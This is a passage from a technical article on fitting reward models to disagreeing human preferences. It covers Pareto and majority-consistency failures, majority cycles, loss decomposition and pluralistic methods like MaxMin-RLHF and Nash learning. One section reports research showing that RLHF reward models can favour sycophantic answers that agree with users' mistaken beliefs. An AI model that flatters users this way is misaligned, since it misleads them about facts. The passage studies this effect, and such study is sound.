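| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| A′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 |
| B′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but the fitted reward ranks C higher. Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. With only these three options, the best-fitting scores are 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A and B differ only by one unit of the first feature, so that feature's weight must be 0.27. B's score, also 0.27, is the sum of the two weights, so the second feature's weight must be zero. Adding the copies changes the weights only slightly, to about (0.26, 0.02). C′ has slightly less of the first feature than C and slightly more of the second, and its fitted score is lower because the first feature's weight is much larger.

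The fit also violates a condition called pairwise majority consistency. The majority's preferences form a consistent ranking, which the weights (1, 1) would reproduce exactly, but the fit returns a different ranking.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When people disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction produces a high loss, so disagreement keeps the weights from growing large. Within that limit, the weights mainly fit comparisons that are common or involve large feature differences. Hollender and Kraiczy show that fixing the length of the weight vector can cause the same failure even with a single, perfectly consistent judge.

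The error in the table is only 0.002 points, which would hardly affect a policy trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The error can be much larger when judges rarely see the relevant pair. For example, if C′ had features (−1, 2), everyone would score it one point above C. But if comparisons among A, B and C vastly outnumbered those involving C′, the fitted reward would put C′ 0.27 points below C.

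### Changing the algorithm, the rewards or the data

Ge and colleagues fix the failure with a different algorithm, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top, at each position choosing the remaining answer with the most majority wins, provided that some set of weights can produce the ranking so far without contradicting a unanimous preference. This restores Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. However, the algorithm requires the majority preference for every pair, and most datasets have only one label per pair. It also determines only the order of the answers, while training with a penalty depends on the sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

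More flexible reward functions can still violate both conditions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. In their example, two-thirds of people want more of one feature and the rest want more of another. The best-fitting polynomial lowers the score when either feature increases, so an answer with slightly more of both scores lower than the original answer. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width.

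Flexibility can still help. The polynomial example needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers for degree d, or 112 answers for degree 10. With a fixed set of answers that have distinct features, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each answer its own score. The fitted reward would then rank answers by Borda count again, so if everyone preferred one answer to another, it would rank higher.

Hollender and Kraiczy restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards by changing the data instead. They assume that feature differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. For the logistic loss, we can see why this works by writing

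log(1 + exp(−z)) = −z/2 + log(2 cosh(z/2)),

where z is the winner's score minus the loser's. The last term is the same for z and −z, so it doesn't depend on who won. With evenly spread directions, its average depends only on the length of the weight vector. The labels therefore affect the direction of the weights only through −z/2, and the fitted weights point along the average of the judges' own weight vectors, after scaling each to length 1. If every judge scores C′ above C, so does this average.

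An average can still overrule a majority. For the judges in the table, it is

0.6 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) = (0.02, 0.42).

Now C′ correctly scores above C. But adding one unit of the first feature and removing half a unit of the second lowers the fitted score, although 60 percent of people would prefer the change. Real answers are also unlikely to differ equally often in every direction of a space with thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the setting as idealized and suggest using it to guide the choice or reweighting of comparisons.

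In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a separate correction to each answer's linear score. Suppose three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. No linear reward can rank the middle answer first, but with a weight of 1 the scores are 0, 1 and 2, so adding 1.001 to the middle score puts that answer first. Their algorithm finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and every majority preference by a chosen margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it drops some of them but keeps every unanimous preference.

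The corrections restore both conditions for the answers that people judged. A new answer has no correction, so its score comes from the linear part alone and can still violate either condition. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for comparisons that the linear part gets wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting linear reward had 16 percent fewer violations than an ordinary logistic fit.

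### Majority cycles

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If each answer had a single score, the log-odds around the cycle would sum to zero, but here they sum to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts 50 percent for every pair.

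In June 2026, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart) split the excess loss into a part that better features could remove and a part that no score could. Let p again be the true preference for the first answer in a pair and q the model's prediction, and let m be the average of p over all pairs that have the same features as this one. Then

excess loss = average of KL(p, m) + average of KL(m, q).

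The first term is the information missing from the features. The second measures how far the remaining preferences are from the model's scores, and it may be above zero even for the best possible score.

Suppose the three answers in the cycle have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the reward model uses only the first feature, A and C have the same input. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B and one-third prefer C to B, so m, the average of the two, is one half for both pairs. It is also one half for A against C, because their inputs are the same. The excess loss is 0.057 per pair, all of it due to the missing feature. If the model uses both features, m equals p and the first term is zero. But the best scores for the three answers are still equal, so the excess loss is still 0.057, now all in the second term.

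Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the first term but can increase the second, because they reveal more preferences that no score can fit. On datasets of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, they often found the lowest total loss with an intermediate number of features. Limited data or restrictions on the fitted score are more likely causes of this than the cycles alone. An unrestricted reward model doesn't have to use added features, so they can't raise its lowest achievable loss.

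The second term can also be large without a cycle. In the Borda example, the majority's order is consistent, but even the best scores have an excess loss of 0.11 per pair, about twice as much as for the cycle.

### An average with the wrong sign

When annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, a developer can also be misled about what a reward model will favor. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models that agree with users' mistaken beliefs. It measures annotators' bias as the average log-odds that they prefer an answer agreeing with the mistake to one correcting it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this average equals the average difference in fitted score between the agreeing and correcting answers.

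Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which the two averages have opposite signs. Answers A and B agree with the user's mistake, while C and D correct it.

| Pair | Share of these comparisons | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | −0.4 |
| A against D | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 0.0 |
| B against C | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | −0.1 |
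| B against D | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 0.3 |

The fitted reward favors correction over agreement, with an average gap of −0.066, even though the average log-odds of 0.316 favor agreement. The logistic fit matches the average win rate, and the agreeing answers win only 48.4 percent of these comparisons. The average log-odds are positive because B's near-certain win over D contributes 0.81, which outweighs the other three pairs.

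Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive average guarantees a positive fitted gap if the model's prediction errors are small enough. With win rates as extreme as 98 percent, this guarantee requires an average error below about 0.6 percentage points, but the average error here is 17 points.

The win rate isn't always a reliable guide either. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, 90 percent of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60 percent of the time, and the other 10 percent win only 0.7 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons, but their average score is 0.14 below that of the corrections. The fitted scores can reflect how bad the worst answers are because all the judges share a low opinion of them. In the strong-minority example, only some people saw a large gap between the answers, and pooling their labels with everyone else's hid it.

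Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, answers that agreed with the belief had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. Some of this difference may come from style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two kinds of answer.

### One reward, several rewards or none

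A developer who wants to treat disagreement explicitly first has to detect it. Pooled labels on one pair aren't enough, because a population of nearly indifferent people could also choose A 49 percent of the time. Asking each person twice would help, because if the two answers are independent, they match 72 percent of the time in the population with a strong minority but only 50 percent if everyone is nearly indifferent.

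If the developer can identify the groups, each group can have its own reward function. A chatbot could then give A to the 30 percent who strongly prefer it and B to everyone else. This works well for personal tastes, but when everyone has to share one answer, as with a public notice or a rule about dangerous requests, the developer has to combine the groups' rewards. Averaging them favors A, but it treats one point of reward as equally valuable to both groups, even though each group's points are measured relative to the noise in that group's choices.

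Rawat describes an alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, as explicitly egalitarian. It chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off group. However, the result depends on where zero falls on each group's scale, which comparisons don't determine. If B scores zero for both groups, the best policy always chooses B, because any chance of A gives the majority a negative expected score. If each group's less preferred answer scores zero instead, the best policy chooses A one time in eleven.

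Another approach is to give each answer a distribution of scores, as the variance-aware reward model does. In the example of a strong minority and a mild majority, the gap between A and B has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 5.0 across people. The developer could see from such a large spread that the choice is controversial, and a cautious policy could avoid answers that some people strongly dislike. But the spread doesn't determine whose preference should prevail. The variance-aware model also satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, so it can't represent a majority cycle.

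A model that predicts the preference for each pair directly, without scores, can represent cycles. Nash learning from human feedback uses such a model to look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Hollender and Kraiczy note that this is equivalent to an older voting method called maximal lotteries, which assigns probabilities to the candidates and picks one at random. The table compares the approaches without any penalty for moving away from a reference model. Its entries for the cycle apply when the three people's preferences are equally strong.

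| Approach | Strong minority for A | Three-way cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted score | B ahead by 0.05 | All scores equal |
| Average of group rewards | A ahead by 2.3 | All scores equal |
| Separate policy for each group | A for 30%, B for 70% | Each group's favorite |
| Nash learning | Always B | Each answer a third of the time |

Nash learning is even less sensitive to intensity than the logistic fit, because it chooses B every time on a 51 percent majority. Rawat reports that Gölz and colleagues proved in 2025 that fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to diverse preferences inevitably loses some welfare, and that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee. That guarantee doesn't ensure a good result in every case, and in the example Nash learning still rejects the answer with the higher average score.

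Dropping the score also makes a reward model less convenient to use. With a score, finding the best of 500 answers takes 500 evaluations. With a model that compares answers directly, there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the comparisons may not produce a single best answer.
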